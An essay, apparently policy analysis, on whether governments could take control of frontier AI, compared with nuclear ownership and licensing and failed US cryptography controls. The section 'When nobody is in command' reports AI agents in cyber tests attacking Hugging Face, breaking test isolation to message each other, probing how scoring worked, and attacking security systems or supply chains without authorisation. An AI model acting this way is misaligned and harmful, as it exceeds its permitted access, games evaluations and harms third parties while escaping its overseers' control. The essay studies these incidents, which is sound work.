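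Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make a fuller case in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). By "normal" they mean that AI resembles electricity or the internet, which changed society profoundly, but over decades. A better model has little effect until companies build products with it, people learn to use them and organisations change how they work. Factories, for example, needed decades to get the full benefit of electric motors, because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work.

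The two authors also separate a system's capability from the power it gives someone to change the world. A highly capable model gives its developer little power if other people decide when to use it and can check what it does. They would therefore rather make society more resilient than keep powerful models in a few hands. To stop fraudulent emails, for instance, they would rely more on email filters than on a model's refusal to write them, since the model often cannot distinguish a fraud from an advertisement. On this view, a state monopoly would be a mistake, because one failure at the centre could affect everyone.

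Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption is persuasive for hospitals and courts, where errors can do serious harm and new systems need approval. It fits attackers less well, because criminals do not seek approval. Slow adoption may even make attacks more dangerous, since organisations that take years to adopt AI are often also slow to fix their security. Narayanan and Kapoor exclude military AI from their analysis, so their essay cannot settle whether AI could rival an army.

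### When nobody is in command

Both sides of this debate tend to assume that somebody controls the capability. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being tested for their cyber abilities broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, investigated in August and found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them from each other, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. Their main aim seems to have been to understand how the test was scored.

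The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, but OpenAI did not find out that its own agents were probably responsible until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. OpenAI then paused some of its training for two weeks and a larger run until 28 August. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cites the incident and Astra's cyber abilities as reasons to strengthen the company's safeguards.

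OpenAI owned the models and could decide who used them, but neither it nor any government had chosen this target. Neither the company nor the state was in command of the capability during the attack.

OpenAI later tested whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of doing a difficult cyber task. With production safeguards off, GPT-5.6 Sol attempted such attacks in 56% of tests that imitated the original conditions, while Astra never did. Four weeks after OpenAI published those results, AISI reported that, in simulations, Astra carried out unauthorised supply-chain attacks, which reach victims through software they rely on, more often than earlier OpenAI models. The Next Web gives the rates as 29.2% for Astra and 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The two tests measured different behaviour, so both results may be accurate. Together they suggest a model can learn to avoid repeating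 one incident and still cause another.

State laboratories have the same problem. AISI disclosed that agents in one of its routine cyber tests had taken sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. It later investigated why Anthropic's Mythos 5 had attempted a supply-chain attack.

These incidents weaken the argument for a government takeover in one respect. If agents do not reliably obey the company that runs them, a government that seizes the company gets the same unreliable agents. It might supervise them better or stop running them, but it could not count on gaining a usable weapon. Agents that nobody commands also pose a different danger from a private army, because a state would have no commander to bargain with and would have to treat them more like a fire or an epidemic.

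### What evidence would show a rival to the state

A more informative test would put a model against a network actively defended by a skilled security team. AISI plans test ranges with active monitoring and real-time responses. If models succeeded there, and then on government networks with their owners' consent, it would be much harder to dismiss the earlier results on the grounds that nobody was defending the networks.

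The harm would also have to last. A company could put serious pressure on a government if it could cut off electricity or pension payments for longer than the government could bear. It would need to be able to start and stop the harm at will, because if it couldn't stop, it would have nothing to offer in return for obedience.

To coerce a state, a company would also need a lead over everyone else. Haigh expects open-weight models with cyber abilities comparable to Astra's to appear during 2027. They would endanger poorly defended networks, but they would end any single company's exclusive control of the capability. A state whose own agencies had the same model could also use it to defend itself.

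The company would also have to survive the state's response. Frontier developers rely on large data centres, and the police can arrest executives or have the power cut off. When the US government ordered Anthropic to restrict access to two models in June 2026, the company complied. The clearest sign that a company rivalled the state would be that a government wanted to give such an order but did not dare, or that the company refused one and kept its models running. Neither had happened publicly by early December 2026. Earlier and more useful warnings would be copies of the weights on hardware beyond the government's reach, and success against live defenders.

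## Nuclear technology, owned by the state and then licensed

Nuclear weapons are the strongest precedent for a state keeping a decisive technology out of private hands, which is why Thompson and Smith compare AI to them. In 1946 the United States took exclusive ownership of the fissile material used in atomic bombs and of the plants that produce it. Over the next fifty years it let private companies own reactors, fuel and finally enrichment plants, but not nuclear weapons.

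### The Atomic Energy Act of 1946

An atomic bomb needs fissile material, which can sustain an explosive chain reaction. Natural uranium won't work because only about 0.7% of it is the fissile isotope, uranium-235. A bomb-maker must either enrich the uranium, raising the share of that isotope, or make plutonium in a reactor. During the Second World War, both methods required plants the size of towns. The US government paid for these plants, at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and Hanford, Washington, as part of the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion.

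The U.S. *Atomic Energy Act of 1946* put nuclear technology under a new Atomic Energy Commission, whose five civilian members the president appointed with the Senate's consent. The Commission took ownership of all fissile material in the country, including any that private researchers might make later, and had to compensate anyone whose material it took. It could lend small amounts to hospitals, laboratories and licensed companies, as long as nobody received enough for a weapon.

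The Commission also became the exclusive owner of every plant that produced fissile material, except research facilities too small to make enough for a bomb in a reasonable time. Mining companies could still own uranium ore, but they needed a licence to sell it after mining it.

Congress barred everyone, including companies and the armed forces, from making or acquiring an atomic weapon without the Commission's authorisation. The Commission built the bombs with the president's consent, which he had to renew at least once a year, and the president decided how many to hand over to the military. Lawyers often cite the act as the only formal statutory basis for the president's authority to launch nuclear weapons, although *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, from The President and the Bomb, points out that the act doesn't mention using them.

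The act abolished patents on inventions useful only for producing fissile material or for atomic weapons. Owners of existing patents received compensation. In 1953, for example, the Commission paid $300,000 for a method of slowing neutrons that Enrico Fermi and his colleagues had patented before the war. Inventors had to report new discoveries to the Commission. They could still patent civilian inventions, but the Commission could license other companies to use them for a reasonable royalty.

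The rules on information went furthest. "Restricted data" meant all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissile material, or using it to generate power, unless the Commission had decided that publication was safe. Unlike ordinary government secrets, which an official has to classify, restricted data was secret from the moment somebody thought of it, even if that person had never seen a government file. Anyone who disclosed it with intent to injure the United States could face the death penalty.

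Congress imposed these controls before anyone knew what peacetime uses atomic energy would have, as it acknowledged in the act's opening section. No company could get a licence for an industrial use until the Commission had reported to Congress on that use's likely effects and Congress had then been in session for ninety days.

There was very little for the state to nationalise. The Commission received most of its property from the army's Manhattan Engineer District, and no private reactor business existed.

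### Private companies in public plants

The state owned the plants that produced fissile material, but the act let the Commission hire contractors to operate them. Contractors had to submit reports, accept frequent inspections and follow the Commission's security rules, and they could not subcontract the work without permission. The FBI investigated contractors' employees before they could see restricted data.

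The chemical company DuPont built and ran Hanford during the war for its costs plus a fee of one dollar, and General Electric took over in September 1946. Union Carbide ran uranium enrichment at Oak Ridge, and the University of California ran Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bombs. Contractors' employees have even assembled finished warheads at the government's Pantex plant in Texas. In Britain, a consortium led by the American company Lockheed Martin ran the Atomic Weapons Establishment until the government took it back in 2021.

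Governments had few people of their own who could build or operate such plants, so they hired these companies but kept ownership of everything and the power to replace the operator. The *Annual Report to Congress of the Atomic Energy Commission for 1964* (1965) describes how the U.S. commission was replacing Hanford's single contractor with several. The Commission considered what each company would do to diversify the local economy, and it let one of them, the Battelle Memorial Institute, also use the government's laboratories for private work.

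If a government did the same with AI, it would own the data centres and the weights while a company's engineers kept training the models. That would be nationalisation in the strict sense, yet the engineers might notice little change apart from the security checks. The state would also still depend on the company's expertise, just as the Atomic Energy Commission owned Hanford but relied on contractors to run it.

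### From ownership to licences

The state's exclusive ownership of the whole technology lasted only eight years. It had failed to preserve the American monopoly on the bomb, since the Soviet Union had tested one in 1949 and Britain in 1952. American companies also wanted to build power stations and sell reactors abroad. In 1954 Congress rewrote the act and added a chapter on international activities. Licensed companies could now own reactors, but the government still owned the fuel and leased it to them.

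A licence alone did not persuade many companies to build reactors. A serious accident could cost more than a power company was worth, and private insurers would cover only $60 million per reactor. In 1957, little more than a decade after the government had forbidden private reactors, the Price-Anderson Act added $500 million of government cover and capped the total liability for one accident at $560 million.

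By 1964 construction was starting on three large commercial plants, but the government still had a monopoly on their fuel. On 26 August President Lyndon Johnson (1964), in *Remarks Upon Signing Bill Permitting Private Ownership of Nuclear Materials*, called compulsory government ownership "no longer appropriate for our growing civilian industry". He added that the government would keep the necessary control of the material. The law permitted private ownership at first, then required it for power-reactor fuel from mid-1973.

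The civilian market was one reason for the change, but the armed forces also had less to lose from it. According to the U.S. Atomic Energy Commission, Johnson twice announced cuts in enriched uranium production that same year, along with a cut in plutonium. A government short of bomb material might have been slower to give up its ownership of other nuclear material.

Enrichment remained government-owned for much longer. Most power reactors use uranium with 3 to 5% uranium-235, and bombs typically use about 90%, but the same kind of plant can produce both. Congress moved the business into a government-owned corporation in the early 1990s, and the government sold that corporation to investors in 1998 for about $1.9 billion. *42 USC 2061* still makes the government the exclusive owner of plants that produce fissile material, but its exemptions for small research facilities, licensed plants and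 the former government corporation's plants cover the whole civilian industry in practice.

The sale turned out badly. The company closed its last large enrichment plant in 2013 and filed for bankruptcy the following year. The main commercial plant left in the country belonged to Urenco, a European company partly owned by the British and Dutch governments, which allows only peaceful uses of its technology. The US government therefore had to meet its military needs with uranium it had enriched years before. It kept its legal authority over enrichment even as the domestic industry under that authority disappeared.

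Private ownership of nuclear weapons remained illegal throughout, and no nuclear-armed state is known to have let a company own one. For reactors and fuel, the American government replaced exclusive possession with an authorisation monopoly, which it exercises through licences. This partly supports Huang's objection to comparing AI with nuclear weapons. Atomic bombs still have no everyday use, but nuclear technology as a whole acquired one, and government ownership declined as that use developed.

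### A hydrogen bomb in a magazine

The secrecy rules stayed in force after state ownership of the fuel ended. In February 1979 Howard Morland, a freelance writer with no security clearance, finished an article on how a hydrogen bomb works for *The Progressive*, a political magazine in Wisconsin. To check its accuracy, the magazine sent it to the Department of Energy, which had taken over the Commission's weapons work. Officials replied that much of it was restricted data and offered to help rewrite it. The magazine refused, and the government sued.

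The press lawyer James Goodale (1979) explained in *Born Classified* that the government's case was unusual because it did not require proof that anyone had classified the information or that Morland had obtained it through a leak. The government only had to show that the article fit the legal definition of restricted data and that the magazine had reason to believe publishing it would harm the United States or help a foreign country.

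On 26 March 1979, in *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren banned the magazine from publishing the article's technical passages. He found that the article contained ideas vital to the bomb that were not publicly available. Even the public parts worried him, because it had taken skill to pick out the relevant facts and combine them. He then compared the consequences of ruling wrongly for either side. He thought a mistaken ruling against the magazine would damage the freedom of the press, which people could repair later, but a mistaken ruling against the government might help to cause a nuclear war.

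The government was soon suppressing information that was already publicly available. According to EBSCO, a reference publisher, an investigator for the American Civil Liberties Union found technical reports on hydrogen bombs in a public library at Los Alamos, and officials reclassified the reports and closed the library. They also classified a letter in which government physicists told a senator where to find the supposed secret in public sources. Seven newspapers printed the letter. In June, Warren held a closed hearing on the magazine's request to lift the ban. His opinion was classified, so the defendants never got to read it.

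The government gave up after other newspapers published the information, and the article appeared in November 1979, according to MTSU's *United States v. Progressive Inc*. The ban had lasted six months and nineteen days, according to *The H-Bomb Case*. No higher court decided whether the ban was constitutional.

The law let the government stop a magazine from publishing, but it could not restore the secrecy of information that several people could work out for themselves. Hydrogen bombs did not spread as officials had feared. Five countries had one in 1979, and only India and North Korea have since claimed to have tested one. Warren had written that nobody builds a hydrogen bomb in the basement, because it takes a large, sophisticated industry. He feared only that the article would save a medium-sized country some time.

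AI has no such second barrier once a model leaks. Morland's article gave at best part of a design, whereas stolen weights are a finished product that runs on modest hardware. Secrecy matters more for AI than it did for the hydrogen bomb, but it would be harder to enforce because many engineers in private companies already know how to train a frontier model.

### The Baruch Plan

While Congress was giving control of the atomic bomb to a single government agency, the Truman administration was offering to transfer it to an international one. In *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the historian Waqar Zaidi and the political scientist Allan Dafoe examine that offer for lessons about AI, starting with plans that scientists and officials had been drafting since 1944.

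The most detailed proposal for international control of atomic energy was the Acheson–Lilienthal Report of March 1946, written largely by a group of consultants that included J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the wartime laboratory at Los Alamos. They thought inspections alone would not be enough to stop countries from building bombs. Their proposed Atomic Development Authority, under the United Nations, would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could contribute to a bomb. It would spread the plants across several countries, so that no country would gain a decisive advantage by seizing the ones on its territory if the system collapsed. Countries could still run their own power reactors on fuel from the authority.

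Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present the American proposal. On 14 June 1946 Baruch told the UN's new atomic energy commission that it had to choose "between the quick and the dead", as Williams (2005) recounts. His version differed from the consultants' report. It left much of the mining and refining to private companies, with inspections and licences. Violators would face swift punishment, possibly including atomic attack, and no member of the UN Security Council could use its veto to protect them. The plan also began with a survey of Soviet uranium and other resources, and the United States would keep its bombs until the final stage.

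Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed nearly the reverse. All countries would ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect, though only the United States had any at the time. Each country would punish violators under its own laws, and the Security Council veto would still apply.

In December 1946 the UN commission voted ten to none for the American plan. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, which in practice was a veto.

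Zaidi and Dafoe think the failure had several causes, any of which might have been enough. One was the order of the plan's steps. Henry Wallace, Truman's commerce secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards to play, American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that the plan asked it to show both at the start. The United States could then have abandoned the plan and kept both the information and its bombs. Inspections were a related problem, because any inspection thorough enough to reassure Washington would also have shown the US Air Force what to bomb.

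Neither government wanted an agreement very much. After Hiroshima, Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that Stalin would never have given it up. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last for years and thought it useful in diplomacy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that by the middle of 1946 the administration had lost whatever hope it had and was negotiating for propaganda. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *The Baruch Plan* calls the plan an "early, serious attempt" at international control. That description seems to fit the work of the consultants who designed the original scheme better than the negotiations over Baruch's version.

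Secrecy also made good policy difficult. In January 1946, American military planners assumed they had 196 atomic bombs when the country had about seven. The domestic dispute over the Atomic Energy Act was another obstacle, because the scientists campaigning for international control spent much of their energy on keeping the Commission civilian.

Talks continued until the Soviet test of 1949, and the UN dissolved its commission in 1952, according to *You need to know about the Baruch Plan*, an essay on the episode's lessons for superintelligent AI. The much weaker International Atomic Energy Agency followed in 1957. Its inspectors check what countries do with their nuclear material, but it does not own the world's mines and plants, which the consultants had wanted an international agency to do.

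The plan's failure is evidence that a state will not hand over a decisive weapon while it distrusts its main rival. It is weaker evidence that no state ever would, since Zaidi and Dafoe warn that this is a single case and the terms clearly favoured one side. More hopefully, they conclude that a frightening new technology can turn a scheme that once seemed naive into official policy within months. But they doubt that better diplomacy would have saved the plan, which might have needed something as drastic as Stalin's death in 1945 or two superpowers of equal strength.

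Several American generals argued instead for attacking the Soviet Union before it had a bomb. By one listener's account, the philosopher Bertrand Russell did too. The United States had the motive that Thompson and Smith attribute to states, but it did not attack. The public was tired of war, the country had only 13 bombs at the end of 1947, and planners did not know where many of the targets were. Officials also believed they had plenty of time.

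### Where the comparison with AI holds

The five features introduced earlier show that nuclear technology was much easier to monopolise in 1946 than frontier AI would be now.

| Feature | Nuclear technology in 1946 | Frontier AI in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Funding | The government | Investors and customers |
| Physical inputs | Fissile material in every bomb | Many advanced chips for training, far fewer to run a copy |
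| Copying | Easy for designs, impossible for bombs | Easy for finished models |
| Civilian market | Almost none | Very large |
| Type of harm | Direct | Mostly indirect, but direct on computer networks |

The government paid to build the nuclear industry itself, so it did not have to buy one out. The Manhattan Project cost $2 billion, roughly $35 billion in today's money. Anthropic alone has promised to pay Google more than three times that for computing power by 2033. A government that took over the AI companies would also have to compensate their shareholders. Zaidi and Dafoe expect private companies to keep advancing AI whatever governments do.

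The comparison is closest for physical inputs. Advanced chips, like enriched uranium, come from a small number of very expensive plants, and a state that controls them can decide who trains the next frontier model. But every new bomb needs at least several kilograms of fissile material, so guarding the material also limits how many bombs anyone can build. A model needs the large cluster of chips only once, for training, and copies can then run on hardware already in thousands of private data centres. Zaidi and Dafoe add that governments can control the nuclear supply chain with relatively little disruption to industry, which is hardly true of computer chips.

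Because nuclear technology had no civilian market in 1946, Congress could make every industrial use wait for a report without taking a product away from anyone. Doing the same with AI now would switch off tools that people and companies use every day. In this respect, AI in 2026 is more like nuclear power after 1964, when the government licensed private reactors and fuel but kept enrichment, the weapons and their secrets for itself. If AI follows the same pattern, a state would license most of it and take exclusive possession of a small, especially dangerous part.

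That division worked for nuclear technology because reactor fuel and bomb material are different substances, and inspectors can tell them apart by measurement. The planners of 1946 hoped to make the difference permanent by "denaturing" reactor fuel, which meant mixing in another isotope to make it hard to use in a bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe regard this as a speculative technical fix that did not work out. In an AI model, the same weights contain the abilities to repair software and to attack it. Like denaturing, the safeguards that developers add may not withstand a determined effort to undo them.

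Nuclear weapons also reached a point where more or better ones added little. Zaidi and Dafoe say a country reaches that point once it can still retaliate after a surprise attack, and they see no obvious equivalent for AI. The US government could cut its production of bomb material in 1964 without becoming less safe. A government that seized the best AI model of 2026 would have to train a better one within a year or so, or a foreign competitor would overtake it.

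## Cryptography, which the state failed to keep

A government can decide who builds a nuclear bomb if it controls the plants that make the material. Encryption scrambles a message so that only the intended reader can understand it, and it requires no special material, only mathematical instructions that any computer can follow. Until the 1970s governments still had most of the expertise, because few other people needed it. The US government then spent more than twenty years trying to slow the spread of strong encryption with secrecy orders, export licences, a criminal investigation and a chip of its own design, but it had largely given up by 2000.

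### A lock that anyone can close

Older ciphers use the same secret key to scramble and unscramble a message, so the two sides must first share that key safely. Sending it by courier works for an embassy but not for an online shop with a million customers.

In 1976 Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the idea of public-key encryption, in which each person has two keys. Anyone may use the public key to lock a message, but only the private key unlocks it. It is like handing out open padlocks and keeping the only key that fits them. The following year three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) turned the idea into a working method, called RSA after their initials. With very small numbers it goes like this:

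1. The recipient multiplies two prime numbers, 3 and 11, to get 33. She publishes 33 along with a second number, 3. Together they are her public key.
2. Someone who wants to send her the number 4 raises it to the power of 3, which gives 64, and divides by 33. The remainder, 31, is the encrypted message.
3. She raises 31 to the power of her private key, 7, and divides by 33. The remainder is 4, the original message.
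4. An eavesdropper who knows that 33 is 3 times 11 can work out the 7. He subtracts one from each prime, multiplies the results to get 20, and looks for a number that leaves a remainder of 1 when he multiplies it by 3 and divides by 20.

Splitting 33 into 3 and 11 takes a moment, but real keys use numbers hundreds of digits long, and nobody has published a way to split those on an ordinary computer in a useful amount of time. Because arithmetic on such large numbers is slow, most programs use it only to agree on a temporary "session key", then encrypt the message with a faster, conventional cipher.

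Mathematicians at GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, had already found much the same methods between 1970 and 1974. GCHQ kept them secret until 1997, but its lead lasted only a few years because outsiders worked out the mathematics themselves.

### Letters and secrecy orders

In July 1977 an NSA employee, J. A. Meyer, warned an engineers' association that its members might break arms-export law by presenting their work on cryptography at a conference. He said he was writing as a private citizen. Hellman presented his students' papers himself so that he would bear the legal risk. The MIT researchers had promised readers of *Scientific American* copies of their paper, but waited some months before mailing thousands of them.

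The government also tried using the Invention Secrecy Act of 1951, which lets it forbid inventors to disclose what is in their patent applications. In 1978 it imposed secrecy orders on George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin, and on a group in Seattle who had invented a voice scrambler. After protests, it lifted both orders within the year. The NSA's director, Bobby Inman, then negotiated a voluntary system in which researchers could send the agency their papers before publication, and many did. But by then the most important papers were already in university libraries all over the world.

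### Encryption as a munition

Americans could encrypt whatever they liked at home, but the government controlled exports of encryption (Blaze, 2011, *Key Escrow from a Safe Distance*). US law classed encryption as a munition, under the same rules as rocket launchers, so a company needed a State Department licence to sell it abroad.

From 1992 companies could fairly easily export mass-market software if its keys were no longer than 40 bits, which allows about a trillion possible keys. Such keys were weak enough that in 1995 a French student found one in eight days by trying keys on spare computers. The government rarely licensed stronger products for export, and few companies wanted to maintain a weak version for foreigners and a strong one for Americans. Blaze recalls that the threat of refusal was enough to discourage the industry from building strong encryption into its products at all.

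The rules had much less effect on people with nothing to sell. In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer and peace activist in Colorado, released a free program called Pretty Good Privacy, or PGP, which gave anyone with a personal computer public-key encryption for email. It soon spread on the internet and abroad. In 1993 the federal government began investigating whether he had exported a munition without a licence. It dropped the case in January 1996 without charging him or saying why.

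By then MIT Press had published PGP's source code, the human-readable text of the program, as a book. Export rules issued later that year exempted printed code but covered the same code on a floppy disk. In 1997 the company that sold PGP shipped a newer version to Europe as printed books, and volunteers scanned the pages to rebuild the working program.

### The Clipper chip

In 1992 AT&T announced a device that would encrypt ordinary phone calls. Officials worried that criminals would use it to defeat wiretaps, so the NSA hurriedly designed a substitute, the Clipper chip. The government promised to buy a large number of AT&T's devices if they contained the chip, and AT&T agreed. The White House announced the scheme in April 1993 and presented it as strong encryption that companies could also export.

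Clipper relied on key escrow, meaning that a third party holds a copy of a key in case the authorities need it. Blaze describes the steps:

1. Each chip had a serial number and its own secret "unit key". Two government agencies each held a share of that key, and one share was useless without the other.
2. When two people made a call, their chips agreed on a session key.
3. Each chip then sent a block of data called the Law Enforcement Access Field. It contained the serial number, a copy of the session key encrypted with the unit key, and a short checksum, a number for detecting errors or tampering.
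4. Police with a warrant could record the call, read the serial number, obtain both shares of the unit key and use them to recover the session key.
5. To stop people from leaving out the block, the receiving chip refused to decrypt anything until it had a valid one.

Matt Blaze, then a researcher at AT&T's laboratories, tested the last step on a card that the NSA had given him. Blaze (1994), *Protocol Failure in the Escrowed Encryption Standard*, showed how to get round it. The receiving chip could not check the serial number or the encrypted session key, because it did not have the other chip's unit key. It could check only the checksum, which was 16 bits long and had 65,536 possible values. A user could feed random blocks to his own chip until it accepted one. The chip at the other end would accept that block too, but the police could learn nothing from it. The user then had the NSA's strong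 cipher without the back door. The search was too slow to be convenient for phone calls, but the delay would hardly have mattered for email.

The story made the front page of the *New York Times*, but Blaze thinks the scheme would probably have failed even without his discovery. The store of keys would have been a target for foreign spies, criminals had no reason to buy a phone that the government had said it could tap, and Clipper required special hardware when ordinary software could encrypt for almost nothing. Only AT&T ever brought a full product to market. The government tried several later versions under the name "key recovery" before giving up.

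### Bernstein's four pages

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, noticed that the export rules restricted encryption programs but not one-way hash functions, which reduce any input to a short string of characters that nobody can feasibly turn back into the original. He wrote a program called Snuffle, less than four printed pages long, that turned a hash function into an encryption system. In 1992 he asked the State Department whether he could publish it. The department replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he would need a licence, at first even for his academic paper about it.

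Bernstein sued in February 1995, and the district judge, Marilyn Patel, held that source code was speech protected by the First Amendment. In late 1996 President Clinton moved authority over civilian encryption from the State Department to the Commerce Department, which issued similar rules. Patel struck those down too, and the government appealed.

Fletcher, Bright and Nelson (1999) decided the appeal in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* by two votes to one. The majority reasoned that cryptographers use source code to exchange ideas, much as mathematicians use equations. A rule that made them get a licence before publishing was therefore a prior restraint, like the order against *The Progressive*'s article on the hydrogen bomb. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export inconsistent with national security or foreign policy, and could delay indefinitely by referring an application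 to the president. No court could review their decision. Unlike in the hydrogen bomb case, the government did not argue that publication would directly and immediately endanger the country.

Nelson dissented, arguing that most people want encryption code for what it does. He saw the code as a tool for building a machine that keeps messages secret, and he considered exporting a tool to be conduct rather than speech, even if professors sometimes use the code to explain their ideas. The majority replied that a small amount of "direct functionality" could not cancel the protection of speech. But they limited their ruling to source code and expressed no opinion on object code, the version a computer runs.

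This decision never took lasting effect, though people often cite it as the moment the courts freed encryption. The appeals court withdrew it in September 1999 to rehear the case with more judges. Before the rehearing, the government loosened its rules again, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel, according to Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too burdensome. At a hearing in October 2002, a government lawyer promised not to enforce several of them, as *The Bernstein Cryptography Case Is Dismissed* (2003) recounts. Patel then ruled that Bernstein faced no concrete threat and so had no standing to sue, but that he could return to court if the government ever threatened him. In a similar case brought by the law professor Peter Junger, a different appeals court held in 2000 that source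 code is protected speech, and that ruling stands.

### Why the controls failed

In 1996 the government relaxed its export rules, letting companies export products with 56-bit keys for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. In January 2000 the government relaxed the rules further, letting companies sell mass-market products of any strength to most countries after a single technical review, and letting programmers publish source code online if they notified the government.

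The most obvious reason the state lost control of cryptography is that software is easy to copy. Officials could not recall PGP once it was on the internet, and a program as short as Snuffle fits in a letter. But copying alone does not explain the timing. Anyone who cared enough could get strong encryption from 1991, yet hardly anyone used it for most of the following decade, because the programs were awkward and the export rules still constrained Microsoft and other companies whose software people already had.

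Commercial demand changed that. Shops and banks needed encryption to do business online, and American software companies complained that the rules were shutting them out of a growing foreign market, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Government Is Dealt Blow on Encryption Code Restraints*. Foreign competition made the complaint hard to dismiss. In 1999 Lance Hoffman and colleagues at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products made in 35 other countries, so by then an American ban mostly benefited foreign makers.

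The courts mattered, but probably the least of the four factors. The government rewrote its rules after unfavourable rulings and before any final one, which suggests that it wanted to avoid a precedent, but no court ever forced it to let companies sell strong encryption abroad. Commercial demand seems to best explain why the government stopped trying to restrict exports. Copying and foreign supply explain why it had little to gain by continuing.

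### What the agencies kept

Losing control of cryptography hampered the police less than they had predicted. Blaze cites the government's count of 3,194 wiretaps in 2010. Investigators encountered encryption in six of them, and it never stopped them from getting the evidence. They had learned to take messages from the computers at either end, where the text is readable. That count predates the encryption that phones and messaging apps now apply automatically, so it is weak evidence of how encryption affects police work today.

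Intelligence agencies could still read far more private communications than the public knew. In June 2013 newspapers began publishing NSA documents copied by Edward Snowden, a contractor for the agency. The documents described a programme, costing about $250 million a year, that influenced the design of commercial products to make their users' communications easier to read, sometimes with the company's cooperation and sometimes without its knowledge. The NSA appeared to have planted a weakness in an official standard for generating the random numbers on which keys depend. It also tapped the cables between Google's data centres, where traffic ran unencrypted, and obtained users' data from American companies under court orders.

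An older operation went further. In 1970 the CIA and its West German counterpart secretly bought Crypto AG, a Swiss company that sold cipher machines to more than a hundred governments, and rigged many of the machines. This in effect nationalised a foreign encryption company, and its customers kept buying from it. *The Washington Post* and the German broadcaster ZDF revealed the full story in 2020.

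On this reading, the state gave up a monopoly it no longer needed, because it could get most of what it wanted through companies, flaws and secret ownership. This is a persuasive account of how the state kept its access, but these methods are fragile. Anyone else who finds a planted weakness can exploit it, and exposure can suddenly end an operation. After Snowden's disclosures, Google encrypted the links between its data centres, Apple encrypted iPhones by default, and WhatsApp did the same for messages. The agencies had lost exclusive possession of strong encryption and had to keep finding new ways around it.

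### Britain and Apple

Britain has since gone back to seeking access openly, within the limits of its secrecy rules. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, the home secretary can give a company a "technical capability notice", which orders it to maintain the technical means of carrying out surveillance warrants. Apple received one in January 2025. The dispute centres on Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting that keeps the keys to a customer's iCloud backups, photos and notes on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a judge orders it to.

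The notice applied to iCloud users worldwide, according to Computer Weekly's *Home Office ‘backdoor’ seeks worldwide access to Apple iCloud users’ data*, but allowed access only under targeted warrants. Those details come from a tribunal document based on "assumed facts", which neither side had confirmed. In February 2025 Apple withdrew the setting in Britain and then challenged the notice before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance.

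The US government took Apple's side. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. According to press reports, including IBTimes UK's *Apple Fights Secret UK Government Backdoor Order*, the Home Office issued a new notice the next month, this time covering only British users. The tribunal dismissed Apple's first claim because circumstances had changed, and Apple brought a second in July 2026.

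The Home Office refused throughout to confirm or deny that any notice existed. Two members of the US Congress told the tribunal that Britain had let Apple brief the American vice-president and attorney general but had forbidden it to discuss the matter further with Congress. On 19 November 2026 the judges confirmed that Apple had received a notice (Carmichael, Chamberlain and Johnson, 2026). They said this was already obvious to "anyone with even a passing interest", as quoted in *UK can’t keep its Apple encryption order secret, tribunal rules* (Stanciuc, 2026). They did not decide whether the notice was lawful, and expect to hear that question in the first half of 2027. Until then the order stands and British customers still cannot use the setting, according to TechRadar's *'A victory for privacy:' UK forced to confirm Apple’s encryption backdoor order*.

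The government's defence resembles the Pentagon's case against Anthropic. A spokesperson argued that a judge can authorise a search of a suspect's home, and that decisions about public safety should be made by elected governments and judges, "not in the boardrooms of technology companies" (Martin, 2026, *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*). Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. Privacy groups add that others can use any back door built for the police. They have a point about scale, because a search warrant covers one house, but withdrawing the setting leaves Apple holding millions of people's encryption keys, which a thief might also obtain.

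So far Britain has got part of what it wanted. Apple can again hand over a British suspect's backups if he has no other protection. But iMessage and FaceTime are still end-to-end encrypted, and a careful criminal can install many other encrypted programs. Like the old export rules, pressure on a company changes what most people use but has little effect on those determined to hide.

### How far encryption resembles AI

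Four of the five features set out earlier made encryption about as hard to monopolise as a technology can be. Universities and companies paid for much of the work that spread it, no scarce material was needed, anyone could copy it, and online commerce gave it a vast civilian market. With the Clipper chip, which only a licensed manufacturer could make, the US government tried to change one of these features by creating a physical chokepoint. The attempt failed because software could encrypt messages without the chip.

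The chips used to train frontier AI are already a chokepoint of that kind, and no programming technique has yet replaced them. Trained weights can be copied as easily as PGP was. But a good mathematician who reads about RSA can write a working version in an afternoon, whereas someone who reads about a frontier model still has to train one or obtain a copy. A copied model also soon falls behind the frontier, while a message encrypted with a long PGP key in 1997 is probably still safe. A state therefore has a better chance of controlling the next AI model than it ever had of controlling the next cipher, but no better chance of recalling a model once copies have spread.

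American courts might also help an AI company less than they helped Bernstein. Hardly anyone could read a model's weights as an explanation of an idea, so weights are more like object code, which the judges in his 1999 case declined to rule on.

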